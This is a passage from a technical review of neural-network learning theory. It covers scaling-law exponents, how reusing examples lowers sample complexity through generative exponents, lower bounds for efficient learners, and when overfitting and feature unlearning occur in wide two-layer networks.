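The exponent for the number of examples depends on the learning rate. To find a direction of strength a_p, SGD needs a learning rate proportional to a_p, or its random errors overwhelm the signal. A fixed learning rate must therefore be small enough for the weakest direction the run will ever find, which slows down learning of all the others. If the researcher chooses the learning rate for each number of examples n, direction p takes about 1/a_p² = p^(2γ) examples, and the loss falls with half the previous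 exponent.

Compute is proportional to m times the number of steps t. For a fixed amount of compute, the best choice of m and t makes the two parts of the loss about equal, which requires t to grow like m^γ.

| What grows | Loss falls as | With γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps t, fixed step size | t^(−(2γ−1)/γ) | 1/t |
| Width m | m^(−(2γ−1)) | 1/m |
| Examples n, step size chosen for n | n^(−(2γ−1)/(2γ)) | 1/√n |
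| Compute C = mt, best split | C^(−(2γ−1)/(1+γ)) | 1/√C |

Ren and colleagues checked the last row by simulation, with d = 2,048, r = 1,024 and γ = 0.8. The measured slope was slightly steeper than the predicted exponent of 1/3, which they attribute to the finite number of directions. The runs used gradient descent on the expected loss, so they don't test the exponent for the number of examples.

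An analysis that does not involve gradient descent also supports that exponent. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) calculate the lowest error that any learner could reach when r is proportional to d and σ has no degree-two part. A direction becomes recoverable only when na_j²/d exceeds a threshold that depends on the noise, the remaining error and the activation, and at that threshold its overlap jumps from zero to a positive value. The number of recoverable directions therefore grows like (n/d)^(1/(2γ)), and the error has the same exponent as in the table. This means the staircase is partly due to the information in the examples, whatever the algorithm. Once all r directions are recoverable, the error falls faster, like 1/n.

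They also trained students with Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, at d = 200, r = 100 and γ = 1. Students with about as many neurons as there were recoverable directions followed the predicted exponents. At 40,000 examples, a student with the teacher's full width did worse than a narrower one, because its extra neurons fitted directions that couldn't be recovered from that many examples. The theory relies on non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, but simulations agree with it.

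In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) study the student only at the end of training. For quadratic students with noisy labels and well-chosen weight decay, they find the same exponent, with n/d in place of n. With too little weight decay, the power law covers only part of the curve. The test error first plateaus, then falls as a power law. It rises again as n approaches d² because the student fits the noise, then falls once more, so measurements over too short a range could give almost any exponent.

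### What this explains about language models

Researchers have reported that language models acquire some abilities suddenly, while the overall loss declines smoothly and predictably. The derivation shows that these can both be true if the loss is a sum over many skills of very different importance. Others had proposed this earlier as a hypothesis about language models. In the "quantization model", for example, a network acquires discrete units of knowledge in order of their contribution to the loss. The teacher-student results show that gradient descent can produce this behaviour in a network whose skills aren't separate from the outset.

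These models don't explain why the exponents have the values they do, because the authors choose γ. Some choice of γ reproduces any exponent between 0 and 1. For example, γ = 0.56 gives a loss that falls like n^(−0.1). Nguyen and Barbier justify assuming a power law by noting that word frequencies and the spectra of natural images follow one. They concede that neither measures the importance of features, and that the assumption leaves out interactions between features.

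A smooth power law isn't evidence of hidden stairs either. Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, put the power law into the inputs instead of the teacher. The variance of the inputs along the k-th direction is proportional to k^(−(1+b)). For a linear student and a small learning rate η, the error is proportional to

Σ λ_k e^(−2ηλ_k t),

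where λ_k is that variance. Every term decays gradually, with no search and no jump. At time t, the terms that remain are roughly those with λ_k below 1/(ηt), and their sum falls like t^(−b/(1+b)). Methods with fixed random features have the same exponent, so this power law doesn't require feature learning.

Worschech and Rosenow also trained a linear student on synthetic images from CIFAR-5m, with labels from a linear teacher. They estimated b at about 0.3, which gives an exponent of about 0.23. The test error followed their theory. With S-shaped activations, spreading the variance over more distinct values shortened the plateau until it disappeared, and slowed the final approach to zero error from exponential to a power law.

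Distinguishing these explanations requires more than a single loss curve. In the model with power-law strengths and a fixed step size, a skill that appears ten times later should contribute a hundredth as much to the loss. γ also determines all the exponents. If the loss falls like m^(−0.2) with width, then γ = 0.6, and the loss should fall like t^(−1/3) with training time. Ren and colleagues cite the scaling laws of language models as motivation but don't compare exponents with them.

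The explanation may also depend on the teacher having only one hidden layer. Nguyen and Barbier extended their calculation to teachers with two hidden layers, both with widths proportional to d. For these teachers, even an ideal learner learns nothing until n is of order r₁d, where r₁ is the width of the teacher's first layer. Beyond that point, the error falls as r₁d/n regardless of the strengths in the output layer, so γ no longer affects the exponent.

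## What does training on the same examples more than once change?

One-pass SGD needs about d² examples to find w* when y = z³ − 3z. If the student takes two gradient steps on each example instead of one, slightly more than d examples are enough. By the second step, the student's weights already depend on the example's label, so the second gradient depends on that label in a different way from the first.

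### Two steps on one example

Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, give a short version of the argument. A single neuron σ(w·x) starts with all its weights at zero. If we ignore the part of the gradient that doesn't contain the label, a step of size η adds ηyσ′(w·x)x to the weights. After the first step,

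w = ησ′(0)yx.

On a fresh example, the neuron's input w·x would be unrelated to the new label. On the same example it equals ησ′(0)y|x|². Since |x|² is close to d, we can take η = c/d for some constant c, and σ′(0) = 1 for simplicity. Then w·x is about cy, and the second step adds

(c/d) yσ′(cy) x.

The first step was proportional to the label. The second is proportional to yσ′(cy), a non-linear function of the label, which we can expand in powers of y:

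yσ′(cy) = y + cσ″(0)y² + ½c²σ‴(0)y³ + …

Averaged over many examples, each power of y contributes its correlation with z to the movement along w*. For y = z³ − 3z, the first three correlations are

E[y·z] = 3 − 3 = 0,

E[y²·z] = 0, because y² is the same for z and −z,

E[y³·z] = E[z¹⁰ − 9z⁸ + 27z⁶ − 27z⁴] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

The cube of the label is correlated with z, even though the raw label isn't. The second step therefore contains a signal that doesn't shrink as d grows, so it exceeds the gradient noise once n is larger than about d.

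Cubing the label helps because it gives more weight to large labels, which have the same sign as z, since z³ − 3z exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2. Smaller labels can have either sign. The label has the opposite sign to z when |z| is below √3 and the same sign when |z| is above √3, and the two parts cancel exactly in E[y·z]. The large labels also make it possible to estimate w* without gradient descent. At d = 1,000, about 180 out of 4,000 examples have a label above 2 or below −2. Multiplying each of these inputs by the sign of its label and averaging gives a vector with an overlap of about 0.7 with w*.

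These 4,000 examples are also far fewer than the roughly 32,000 that a correlational query learner needs for this teacher. That bound doesn't apply here because neither this shortcut nor the second gradient is a correlational query.

### Hidden progress

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, analysed the same effect with whole batches, where n is proportional to d and the weights start at their usual length. After one step, a neuron's input on training example i is roughly

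w·x_i + cy_iσ′(w·x_i) + noise,

where w is the starting vector and the noise comes from the other n − 1 examples. Each of them contributes a term of size about 1/√d, so together they add up to something of constant size, comparable to the term that contains y_i.

If the teacher has no linear part, the neuron's overlap with w* is still only about 1/√d after the first step. But that step has made the neuron's response to each training example depend on that example's label, which the overlap doesn't measure. In the second step, this dependence turns the weights towards w*. Dandi and colleagues call this "hidden progress". It would be lost if the second step used a fresh batch, because the weights contain no information about the new labels.

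Dandi and colleagues trained a single ReLU neuron at d = 5,000 with batches of 15,000 examples and averaged the results over 32 runs. On the degree-three Hermite polynomial, the neuron gained a clear overlap with w* in two steps when it reused its batch, but none when it received a new batch at each step. On the degree-four polynomial, it failed either way. This link function is even, so the neuron's response to an example can depend on z only through quantities that are the same for z and −z. The product of these quantities with z averages to zero. They prove that no fixed number of steps on a batch of order d can find w* when the link function is even.

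When the teacher has several hidden directions, other symmetries cause the same difficulty. For example, if swapping the directions of two teacher neurons leaves the teacher's output unchanged, two steps can recover only the average of those directions. But on a teacher with two hidden directions and leap three, the student found both directions in two steps when it reused the batch, and only the first when it used fresh batches. These results refuted a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reuse could not reduce the number of examples needed below about d^(leap/2).

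The theorem requires a smooth activation whose derivatives at zero are all non-zero, so it doesn't formally cover the ReLU neuron in the experiments. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) finds the same contrast when the width grows in proportion to d. After two steps on the same batch, the first-layer weights can align with the direction of a degree-three Hermite teacher. If the second step uses a fresh batch, they never align with a direction whose information exponent is above one.

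Reusing examples is also closer to usual practice than one-pass SGD is. Dandi and colleagues add that real examples are strongly correlated, so even a single pass over a real dataset may behave partly like training with repetition.

### The generative exponent

If training can transform labels, the information exponent no longer determines how hard a teacher is. Damian and colleagues replaced it in their 2024 paper on single-index models. For every degree k, they consider the function

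ζ_k(y) = E[h_k(z) | y],

the average of the k-th Hermite polynomial over all examples with label y. The generative exponent k* is the lowest k ≥ 1 for which this function isn't zero for essentially every label. It is also the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce, and ζ_k* itself is a transformation that achieves it.

To find k*, we group the examples by label and compare the distribution of z in each group with a standard Gaussian. If the mean of z differs from 0 for some labels, k* is 1. If the mean is 0 for every label but the variance differs from 1 for some, k* is 2. Sliced inverse regression relies on differences in the mean, and Cook and Weisberg's variant relies on differences in the variance.

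For polynomials, k* is at most 2, because very large labels occur only when |z| is large, which raises the average of z² among those examples. It is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others, so a Hermite polynomial of degree 101 has k* = 1.

The function y = z²e^(−z²) has k* = 4, and a short calculation shows why no transformation of its labels helps. Consider the examples with y = 0.3. They have z² = 0.489 or z² = 1.781, one on each side of 1. The relative probability of each value is proportional to 1/|1 − z²|, which gives about 60% and 40%, and the average of z² is

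0.6045 × 0.489 + 0.3955 × 1.781 = 1.000.

The same cancellation occurs for every other label, so the variance of z is always 1. The mean and the third moment are zero by symmetry. Only the fourth moment reveals the direction. At y = 0.3, it is about 1.4, compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian.

| Link function | s | k* | One-pass SGD | Two steps per example | Lower bound for efficient methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
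| z² | 2 | 2 | d log d | d log d | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d³ | d log d | d |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d³ | d² |

The rates leave out constants and slowly growing factors. The column for two steps per example comes from Lee and colleagues, and the last column from Damian and colleagues.

The information exponent can be infinite even when k* is finite. Suppose y = zξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise independent of the input. The average label is then zero at every input, so the information exponent is infinite and the student has nothing to learn from the squared loss. But the average of y² at each input is z², so k* = 2, and squaring the labels turns the problem into noisy phase retrieval.

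### From a direction to a low test error

A network can have some overlap after two steps and still predict poorly. Lee and colleagues prove that a two-layer student that draws a new batch after every two steps can learn any single-index polynomial to a vanishing test error. It needs about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, but the constant in front of d grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree. They show that for each polynomial some power of the label has information exponent 1 or 2, and that the required power depends only on the degree.

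The proof needs a modified form of SGD. In one-pass SGD, a smaller step size reduces the shrinkage from rescaling the weights faster than it reduces the signal. When examples are reused, the signal may scale with a high power of the step size, so reducing the step size no longer helps. Lee and colleagues instead move the weights only a small fraction of the way after each pair of steps, which multiplies the signal by that fraction and the shrinkage by its square. They also train one layer at a time and give each neuron its own randomly chosen polynomial activation.

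Their experiment used a more ordinary procedure. They trained 1,024 ReLU neurons on y = z³ − 3z, up to scaling, with 16,384 steps of gradient descent on one fixed training set. The test error became small once n was roughly proportional to d. One-pass SGD on the same network didn't achieve weak recovery even when n was on the order of d².

*Repetita Iuvant* studies a method that processes one example at a time. For each example, the method takes a trial step and then computes the gradient at the new point using the same example. Optimisers such as extragradient methods and sharpness-aware minimisation already do this for other reasons. The method achieves weak recovery for every polynomial teacher, with one or several hidden directions, from at most about d(log d)² examples.

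*Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* points out that these two-step methods are equivalent to one-pass SGD with a different loss function, so transforming the labels beforehand could give the same benefit while using every example once. For even link functions, however, the paper finds an advantage of repetition that changing the loss can't reproduce. Transforming the labels can't lower the exponent of these functions below 2, so one-pass SGD still needs about d log d examples.

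Full-batch training doesn't automatically remove the logarithm either. For y = z² and the correlation loss, gradient descent with very small steps converges to the leading eigenvector of

Σ y_i x_i x_iᵀ.

In this sum, the direction w* gets about 2n more than a typical direction. But example i adds about dy_i in the direction of its own input, and the largest of the n labels grows like 2 log n. At d = 1,000 and n = 5,000, the largest label is typically about 14, so that example adds about 14,000 in its own direction, which is more than the gain of 10,000 along w*. The paper proves that this method fails whenever n is much smaller than d log d.

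Truncating the quadratic link function removes these extreme labels. Full-batch training then needs on the order of d examples, whereas one-pass SGD on the same truncated function still needs d log d. With the squared loss and small starting weights, about log d steps are enough for the overlap to approach 1. The saving in examples is modest, since log d is only about 7 at d = 1,000.

### Several hidden directions

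Damian and colleagues extended the exponent to multi-index models in *The Generative Leap*. A learner finds the hidden directions in stages. The exponent of each stage is the lowest degree at which the projections onto the remaining directions differ from a standard Gaussian, given the label and the projections onto the directions already found. The generative leap, again written k*, is the largest of these exponents.

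The number of examples that efficient methods need is of order

d^max(1, k*/2).

The lower bound applies to low-degree polynomial methods. A spectral algorithm, not a neural network, achieves the matching upper bound. It computes Hermite features of every input, multiplies the features of each pair of different examples, and weights each product by how similar the two labels are. The leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix span the next group of directions. Because the similarity weights act like infinitely many label transformations at once, the algorithm doesn't need to know the link function. It leaves out the product of each example with itself because the noise from these products would raise the number of examples needed from d² to d^(7/3) when k* = 4.

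Intersections of half-spaces, all polynomials and ReLU networks of any fixed depth have a generative leap k* of at most 2, so order d examples suffice for them. The product z₁z₂z₃ of three Gaussian projections is one such polynomial, and when its label is unusually large, some of the projections must be large. The parity sign(z₁z₂z₃) takes only two values, so any transformation of the label only rescales and shifts it. Its generative leap is 3, so it requires more examples, about d^1.5.

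Small changes to the teacher can also lower a high exponent. Damian and colleagues prove that k* is at most 2 for almost every linear transformation applied to the projections before the link function. For example, stretching z by 1% is enough to lower the exponent of z²e^(−z²). At a fixed d, a small stretch may help very little, because the new degree-two signal is weak.

The constants can hide real difficulty as well. For the teacher

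y = z₁² + … + z_{r−1}² + sign(z₁⋯z_r),

the first stage finds the subspace of the first r − 1 directions but not the individual axes. To use the parity, a learner must identify those axes. Damian and colleagues conjecture that the number of examples then grows exponentially with r, even though it stays proportional to d.

### Why the first layer needs more than a few steps

Zhang and colleagues proved that a network can learn polynomial teachers from a near-linear number of examples, about d, and the computing time is only about d². Both figures ignore factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. Neither can be improved much, because just reading d examples with d coordinates each takes d² operations.

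In their proof the loss function transforms the label, and the repeated steps amplify the signal. When the weights are tiny and the activation is locally quadratic, each step multiplies every neuron's weight vector by the same matrix,

M = (1/n) Σ ℓ_i x_i x_iᵀ,

where ℓ_i is the slope of the loss on example i when the student's output is zero. Averaged over all possible inputs, M has r non-zero eigenvalues, all belonging to the hidden subspace. Suppose that the largest is 1 and the smallest is 1/κ. A finite training set adds noise of size about √(d/n).

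A random start has a component of about 1/√d in each hidden direction. After T steps, the weakest hidden component is about κ^(−T)/√d, while the noise has shrunk to about (d/n)^(T/2). For the signal to match the noise, we need

n ≥ κ²d^(1+1/T).

With one step this is order d², as in the earlier analysis of a single large step. With two steps it is order d^1.5, and with three it is order d^(4/3). At d = 1,000, leaving out κ², these are 1,000,000, about 32,000 and 10,000. The exponent stays above 1 for any fixed number of steps, so T has to grow with d to bring it down to 1.

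T can't grow too fast, though, because each step also favours the strongest hidden direction over the weakest by a factor of κ. After too many steps, all neurons end up pointing the same way. Zhang and colleagues balance the two effects by stopping after about √(log d / log κ) steps. For κ = 2, their guarantee requires n to be of order d^1.63 at d = 1,000 and d^1.45 at d = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the near-linear rate applies only when d is very large.

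The theorem also assumes that one loss function reveals all r directions at once, which excludes teachers that have to be learned in several generative stages. The squared loss isn't suitable for h₄(z₁) + h₄(z₂), for example, because its slope is proportional to the label, so M contains no signal. The Huber loss restores the degree-two signal because it becomes linear for large errors, which limits the influence of large labels.

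Zhang and colleagues also trained four quadratic neurons with Adam on a teacher with two hidden directions, z₁² + ½z₂² up to scaling. They searched for the smallest α such that n = d^α examples gave a low test error, and found that this α fell towards 1 as d grew. The experiment didn't use the theorem's tiny starting weights or separate stage for each layer.

### Fewer examples at the price of more computing

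When k* exceeds 2, gradient methods can do better than simple batch reuse. The guarantee of Lee and colleagues then requires d^(k*−1) examples, which is d³ for z²e^(−z²), while the lower bound for that function is d². One-pass SGD has the same gap, which smoothing closes.

In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) combine a gradient that transforms the labels with random weight perturbations that act as smoothing. They prove that a two-layer network trained this way needs only about d^(k*/2) examples for any k* ≥ 2. In simulations on z²e^(−z²), they varied n and d and plotted lines of equal overlap on logarithmic axes. The slopes were close to 2, as the theory predicts. They measured the average overlap of the eight best-aligned neurons, so the result shows only that some neurons found w*.

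If w* has only q non-zero coordinates, with q much smaller than √d, a version of the method adapted to sparse directions needs even fewer examples, about q^k*. For q = 10, d = 10,000 and k* = 4, that is 10,000 examples instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

With unlimited computing time, a learner can search exhaustively over candidate directions and needs only order d examples, whatever the exponent. Mean-field Langevin training comes closer to this extreme of few examples and long computation. It runs gradient descent on the whole training set and adds random noise to every neuron's weights at each step. The noise keeps moving the weights even where the loss is flat, so a neuron can eventually reach an informative direction, but this may take extremely long in high dimensions.

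Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2025), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, prove that the number of examples mean-field Langevin dynamics needs is almost proportional to an effective dimension, which can be far smaller than the input dimension d when the data have suitable structure. Neither the information exponent nor the generative exponent affects this rate. But the computing time may grow exponentially with the effective dimension in the worst case. They also give conditions that keep the time polynomial when the weights are confined to a curved surface such as a sphere.

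*The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) describes the distribution that this training eventually settles into when the weights lie on a sphere and the link function is known. When the temperature, which corresponds to the amount of added noise, is low, the neurons cluster around the hidden directions even though the noise pushes them apart. The error under this final distribution falls like d/n for one hidden direction and like rd/n for r of them, up to logarithmic factors.

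### What the lower bounds rule out

Damian and colleagues prove the bound of order d^(k*/2) for two classes of algorithm. One is statistical query learners, which can query the average of any function of the input and the label, and receive an answer about as accurate as an average over n examples. These functions include every transformation of the label, so the class is much larger than that of correlational query learners.

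The argument compares the real data with data in which the labels have the same distribution but are independent of the inputs. Measured against this baseline, two teachers whose directions have overlap ρ are correlated by

Σ λ_k²ρ^k,

where λ_k² is the average of ζ_k(y)² over the labels. The first non-zero term has degree k*, so k* takes the place of s in the argument for correlational queries, and the number of examples needed becomes d^(k*/2) instead of d^(s/2).

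Methods in the second class compute a low-degree polynomial in all the data, of degree roughly (log d)², and use its value to decide whether the labels depend on the inputs at all. With noticeably fewer than d^(k*/2) examples, these methods can't detect the dependence. Recovering w* is at least as hard as detecting the dependence, because recovering it would also reveal the dependence.

The low-degree conjecture, which is unproved, would extend this conclusion to all polynomial-time algorithms, for problems that are robust to a little noise. The two theorems don't assume anything about how hard other problems are, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis does about the logic problem 3-SAT.

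More computation can also lower the barrier gradually. A polynomial of degree D takes about d^D operations to compute, and the bound for that degree is d^(k*/2)/D^(k*/2−1) examples. When k* = 4, doubling the degree halves the number of examples but squares the computing time.

Some algorithms outside both classes do better on special noiseless problems. One is lattice reduction, a method for finding small whole-number relations between vectors. If the link function is periodic and the labels are exact, it can use the exact arithmetic of the labels to recover w* from fewer examples than the statistical query bound allows. For certain noisy single-index teachers, however, Damian and colleagues cite a result that no polynomial-time algorithm can recover w*, however many examples it has, under a standard type of cryptographic assumption.

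Defilippis and colleagues find that strong noise can also make a teacher hard to learn, even if its generative exponent k* is at most 2. Efficient methods may then need far more examples than suffice in principle. Averaging over strong noise makes any smooth function of the label almost linear in the noiseless label, so a transformation such as cubing loses much of its advantage. Noise also makes repeated passes risky, because a student that sees the same labels again can start to fit their errors.

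## When does a gap between training and test error open?

One-pass training opens almost no gap between training and test error, because each example is new to the network when it is used. Repeating examples can open a gap, and memorising them is easy in high dimensions. In a linear student, f(x) = w·x, with input dimension d = 1,000, a gradient step on one example adds a multiple of its input x to w. This changes the output on that example in proportion to |x|², which is about 1,000, and the output on an unrelated input x′ in proportion to x·x′, which is typically about 32 in size. A step can therefore remove most of the error on one example, including the part caused by label noise, while barely changing the output on any particular new input. When the example is used again, the student's error on it is already smaller than on a fresh one.

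Repeated passes over the training data make a gap possible. Montanari and Urbani calculated how soon it opens in wide two-layer networks. They found that the network learns the hidden direction early and fits the noise much later, and that the interval between the two grows with the network's width.

### Three stages of training

Their teacher has one hidden direction, a link function with a linear part, and Gaussian noise in the labels. The student is a two-layer network whose first-layer weight vectors always have length 1. All its second-layer weights start at the same value, for example 1, and by symmetry they stay roughly equal, so a single number, *a*, describes them. Training follows gradient flow, which is full-batch gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

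The number of examples is n = αmd, where α (without an index) is the number of examples per first-layer weight. At α = 0.3 the network has about three weights for every example, enough to fit any labels. Montanari and Urbani keep α fixed and let n and d grow first, then the width m. They choose the unit of time so that the time needed to learn the hidden direction doesn't depend on m.

| Stage | Time | Second-layer weights | Training and test error |
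|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | order 1 | order 1 | fall together |
| Slow change | between 1 and m | growing, but well below √m | training error falls slowly, small gap |
| Overfitting | order m | order √m | training error falls to 0, test error rises |

If the activation matches the link function, both errors approach the variance of the noise during feature learning. The test error then stays roughly constant for a long time. Finally the network starts to fit the noise, and its test error climbs to that of a kernel method. (Grokking is the reverse case, in which the test error falls long after the training error.)

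### Why fitting the noise takes so long

Let g_i be the noise in label i, with variance 1. If a network f reproduces every label, its outputs include the noise, so the average of g_i f(x_i) over the training set must be about 1. How large can this average be?

For a single linear neuron, f(x) = w·x, it is the scalar product of w with the vector (1/n) Σ g_i x_i. That vector has length about √(d/n), and w has length 1, so the average is at most √(d/n) whichever way the neuron points. A non-linear activation whose slope never exceeds 1 can't do better, up to constants. The network averages m such neurons and multiplies each by a, so its own correlation with the noise is at most

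a√(d/n).

Montanari and Urbani take this bound from a 1996 theorem by Peter Bartlett. Because n/d = αm, fitting the noise exactly requires a to be at least √(αm), which is of order √m. For smaller a, the same inequality implies that the training error can't fall below (1 − a√(d/n))².

The time this takes follows from the growth rate of a. Under gradient flow, each second-layer weight changes at a rate of α times the average product of the neuron's output and the network's remaining error. Once the network has learned the teacher, the remaining error is mostly noise, so by the argument above this product is at most about √(d/n) on average. The weight a therefore grows at a rate of at most α√(d/n) = √(α/m). Growing to √(αm) at this rate takes a time of

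√(αm) / √(α/m) = m.

Take m = 400 and α = 0.3. Then n = 120d, √(d/n) is 0.091 and √m is 20. Leaving out constants that depend on the activation, and counting time from the end of feature learning with a = 1, the estimate gives:

| Second-layer weight a | Lowest possible training error | Earliest time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 73 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 146 |
| 11 | 0 | 365 |

Feature learning is much faster than fitting the noise. In Montanari and Urbani's equations for very wide networks, the overlap rises from 0 to one half in about 3 units of time for the teacher used in their runs. A network with 1,600 neurons would need second-layer weights of about 22 to fit the noise, and growing them would take about 1,500 units of time. So at fixed α, larger networks start to overfit later, even though they have more parameters.

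The second-layer weights have to grow with √m when α is fixed, which means a network four times as wide also gets four times as many examples. They don't have to grow this way if n/d stays fixed as the width grows. Montanari and Urbani held the second-layer weights at 1 and trained on pure noise of variance 1. For one choice of activation, even infinitely wide networks could fit the labels whenever n was below about 1.18d. The separation is also less clear when the noise is weak. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the network of 400 neurons can fit the noise with second-layer weights of only 3.3.

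### How far to trust the calculation

The growth estimate gives only a lower limit on the time. To describe the training itself, Montanari and Urbani used dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces the equations for all the weights with equations for a few averages. The error on each training example is a complicated random function of the weights, so they approximated it with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. Their equations are exact for this Gaussian model when n and d are large, but not for the real network. Equations without the approximation exist, but they are too complicated to analyse when m is large.

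Montanari and Urbani compared the predictions with SGD on real two-layer networks. On pure noise, the second-layer weights stayed almost constant until a time that increased with m, and then the training error quickly fell to zero. The theory matched these runs quantitatively. When they plotted a/√m against t/m, the curves for different widths nearly coincided, as they should if overfitting takes a time of order m. They also trained networks on a single-index teacher (d = 200, α = 0.3, noise of standard deviation 0.3) and report that the theory describes real networks well. They expect the same separation of timescales without the Gaussian approximation, but say their simulations only partly confirm this.

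They prove a much weaker result without it. The gap is at most of order (1 + t)²/√m, so it stays small as long as t is well below m^(1/4). For m = 400, m^(1/4) is about 4.5, which is barely later than feature learning. The proof allows the second-layer weights to grow at a constant rate, whereas in the approximate theory they grow far more slowly. The exact timing of overfitting is also uncertain. With a teacher present, the second-layer weights at first grow even more slowly than on pure noise, by an amount proportional to t/m. The numerical solutions indicate that these weights still reach order √m at a time of order m, but they don't show how abruptly this happens.

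### How the network loses the hidden direction

As the network overfits, the overlap between its neurons and w* falls from nearly 1 to about 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning.

The Hermite formula shows why the test error ends up where it does. Suppose every neuron has overlap ρ with w* and otherwise points in a random direction of its own. Averaging over many neurons removes the random parts, which leaves an output of

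a (β₁ρ h₁(z) + β₂ρ² h₂(z) + β₃ρ³ h₃(z) + …),

where β_k are the Hermite coefficients of the activation. If the activation matches the link function, the correct output has a = 1 and ρ = 1. As a grows, the network can keep the linear term right by reducing ρ so that aρ stays at 1, and in the numerical solutions aρ does stay close to 1. But the cubic term then shrinks to a fraction aρ³ = 1/a² of its correct size. At a = 11 less than 1% of it remains. The network still predicts the linear part of the teacher and has lost the rest, just like a kernel method with too few examples to learn non-linear functions.

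With the settings used for the runs at d = 200, the linear part of the teacher has variance 0.9, the cubic part 0.167 and the noise 0.09. At the end of feature learning, the test error can be close to 0.09. After overfitting, the cubic part and the noise together contribute 0.257 to the test error. The fitted noise also makes the network's outputs on new inputs fluctuate, which adds at most about 0.04 according to the theory for wide networks. So the test error roughly triples while the training error goes to zero.

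The best time to stop is therefore the end of feature learning. Theorists already understood early stopping well for linear models. In wide networks of this kind, the stopping time doesn't have to be precise, because the test error stays nearly constant between feature learning and overfitting. Diffusion models, which generate images, show a similar separation between learning and overfitting.

Stopping early doesn't help a network whose second-layer weights start at order √m. It learns the linear part of the teacher within a time of order 1/m. Its first-layer weights then move a long way at right angles to w*, which lowers the training error but not the test error. If the starting weights are large enough, the network fits all the noise in a time of order 1, without going through the stage in which it would have learned the non-linear part. Large weight movements are therefore not evidence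 that the network has learned any features.

Narrower networks can also memorise without first learning the features. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Nwemadji, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied students with many neurons, but far fewer than d. For a quadratic activation, their equations have a solution in which the student's weights depend strongly on the training data but no student neuron matches a particular teacher neuron. The student's neurons specialise only if the number of examples is a large enough multiple of the number of weights.

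### A signal that appears and disappears

Montanari and Urbani's inputs have the same variance in every direction. When the variances differ, even a linear student can find a hidden direction and lose it again. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, studied a student that multiplies the input x by a d × d matrix A. The correct output is θ(v·x)v plus noise, where v is the hidden direction and θ is the signal strength. They asked when v becomes visible in A + Aᵀ as an eigenvalue outside the band that comes from noise and random starting weights. A large gradient step makes w* visible in a similar way.

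In their main example, half of the input directions are strong and the other half have one tenth of the amplitude. Gradient flow learns at a rate proportional to the squared amplitude, so it takes 100 times as long in the weak directions. The weak directions are also more sensitive to noise, because the student has to divide by a small amplitude to fit the labels there.

| Time | Share of the signal learned, strong directions | Share learned, weak directions | Noise amplitude in the weak directions |
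|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 6.3 |
| very late | 100% | 100% | 10 |

The noise amplitude in the strong directions never exceeds 1 on this scale, so these directions reveal v early on. Later, noise in the weak directions widens the band until it covers the separate eigenvalue. In simulations with d = 500 dimensions, 500 examples and θ = 6, the eigenvalue left the band and later rejoined it, as the theory predicts.

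A weaker signal never becomes visible, and a stronger one appears and stays. Coeurdoux and colleagues conjecture that these are the only other possibilities, but they haven't proved it in general. When the amplitudes are equal, a signal that has become visible can't disappear. The temporary signal also appeared in simulations with a smooth range of amplitudes and in non-linear networks. Coeurdoux and colleagues' optimal stopping time maximises the overlap between the separate eigenvector and v. It falls within the period when v is visible, but the test error may be lowest at a different time.

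### Losing features on fresh data

Fitting noise isn't the only way to lose a hidden direction. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, analysed one-pass SGD in the limit of infinite width, where there is no gap and noise in the labels averages out. The expected loss, apart from the noise, is

Σ (α_k − aβ_kρ^k)²,

where α_k are the teacher's Hermite coefficients, and SGD follows its slope in a and ρ.

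Take the teacher y = h₁(z) − h₂(z) and the activation h₁ + h₂, whose quadratic part has the wrong sign. The loss is then

(1 − aρ)² + (1 + aρ²)².

The loss is 2 at the start, when a = 1 and ρ = 0. The linear term soon raises the overlap ρ to about 0.3, and the loss falls to about 1.7. The loss can fall further if aρ approaches 1 while aρ² becomes small, which requires a to grow and ρ to shrink. The overlap therefore declines towards zero, in proportion to t^(−1/3), and the loss approaches 1, the error of a student that learns only the linear part. The test error improves throughout this decline, even though the network is losing the hidden direction. If the quadratic parts have the same sign, the overlap goes to 1 instead.

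Imai and colleagues show that unlearning can occur when the activation has a low-degree non-linear part that the teacher either lacks or has with the opposite sign. The starting value of a can also decide the outcome, because a large value brings the network early on to a small overlap, which is more likely to drift towards zero. Their theorem assumes that the overlap adjusts much faster than a, an assumption they support with simulations and an argument for small overlaps. In networks of 500 and 1,000 neurons with d = 10,000, they saw the overlap decay gradually as the second-layer weights grew.

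They present this as a more precise account of the unlearning that Montanari and Urbani found, but the two mechanisms differ. In Montanari and Urbani's main case, the activation and link function match. An infinitely wide network would then keep its overlap near 1, and noise in a finite training set drives the weights away. A fall in overlap during training doesn't show that the network is overfitting unless the gap is growing too.

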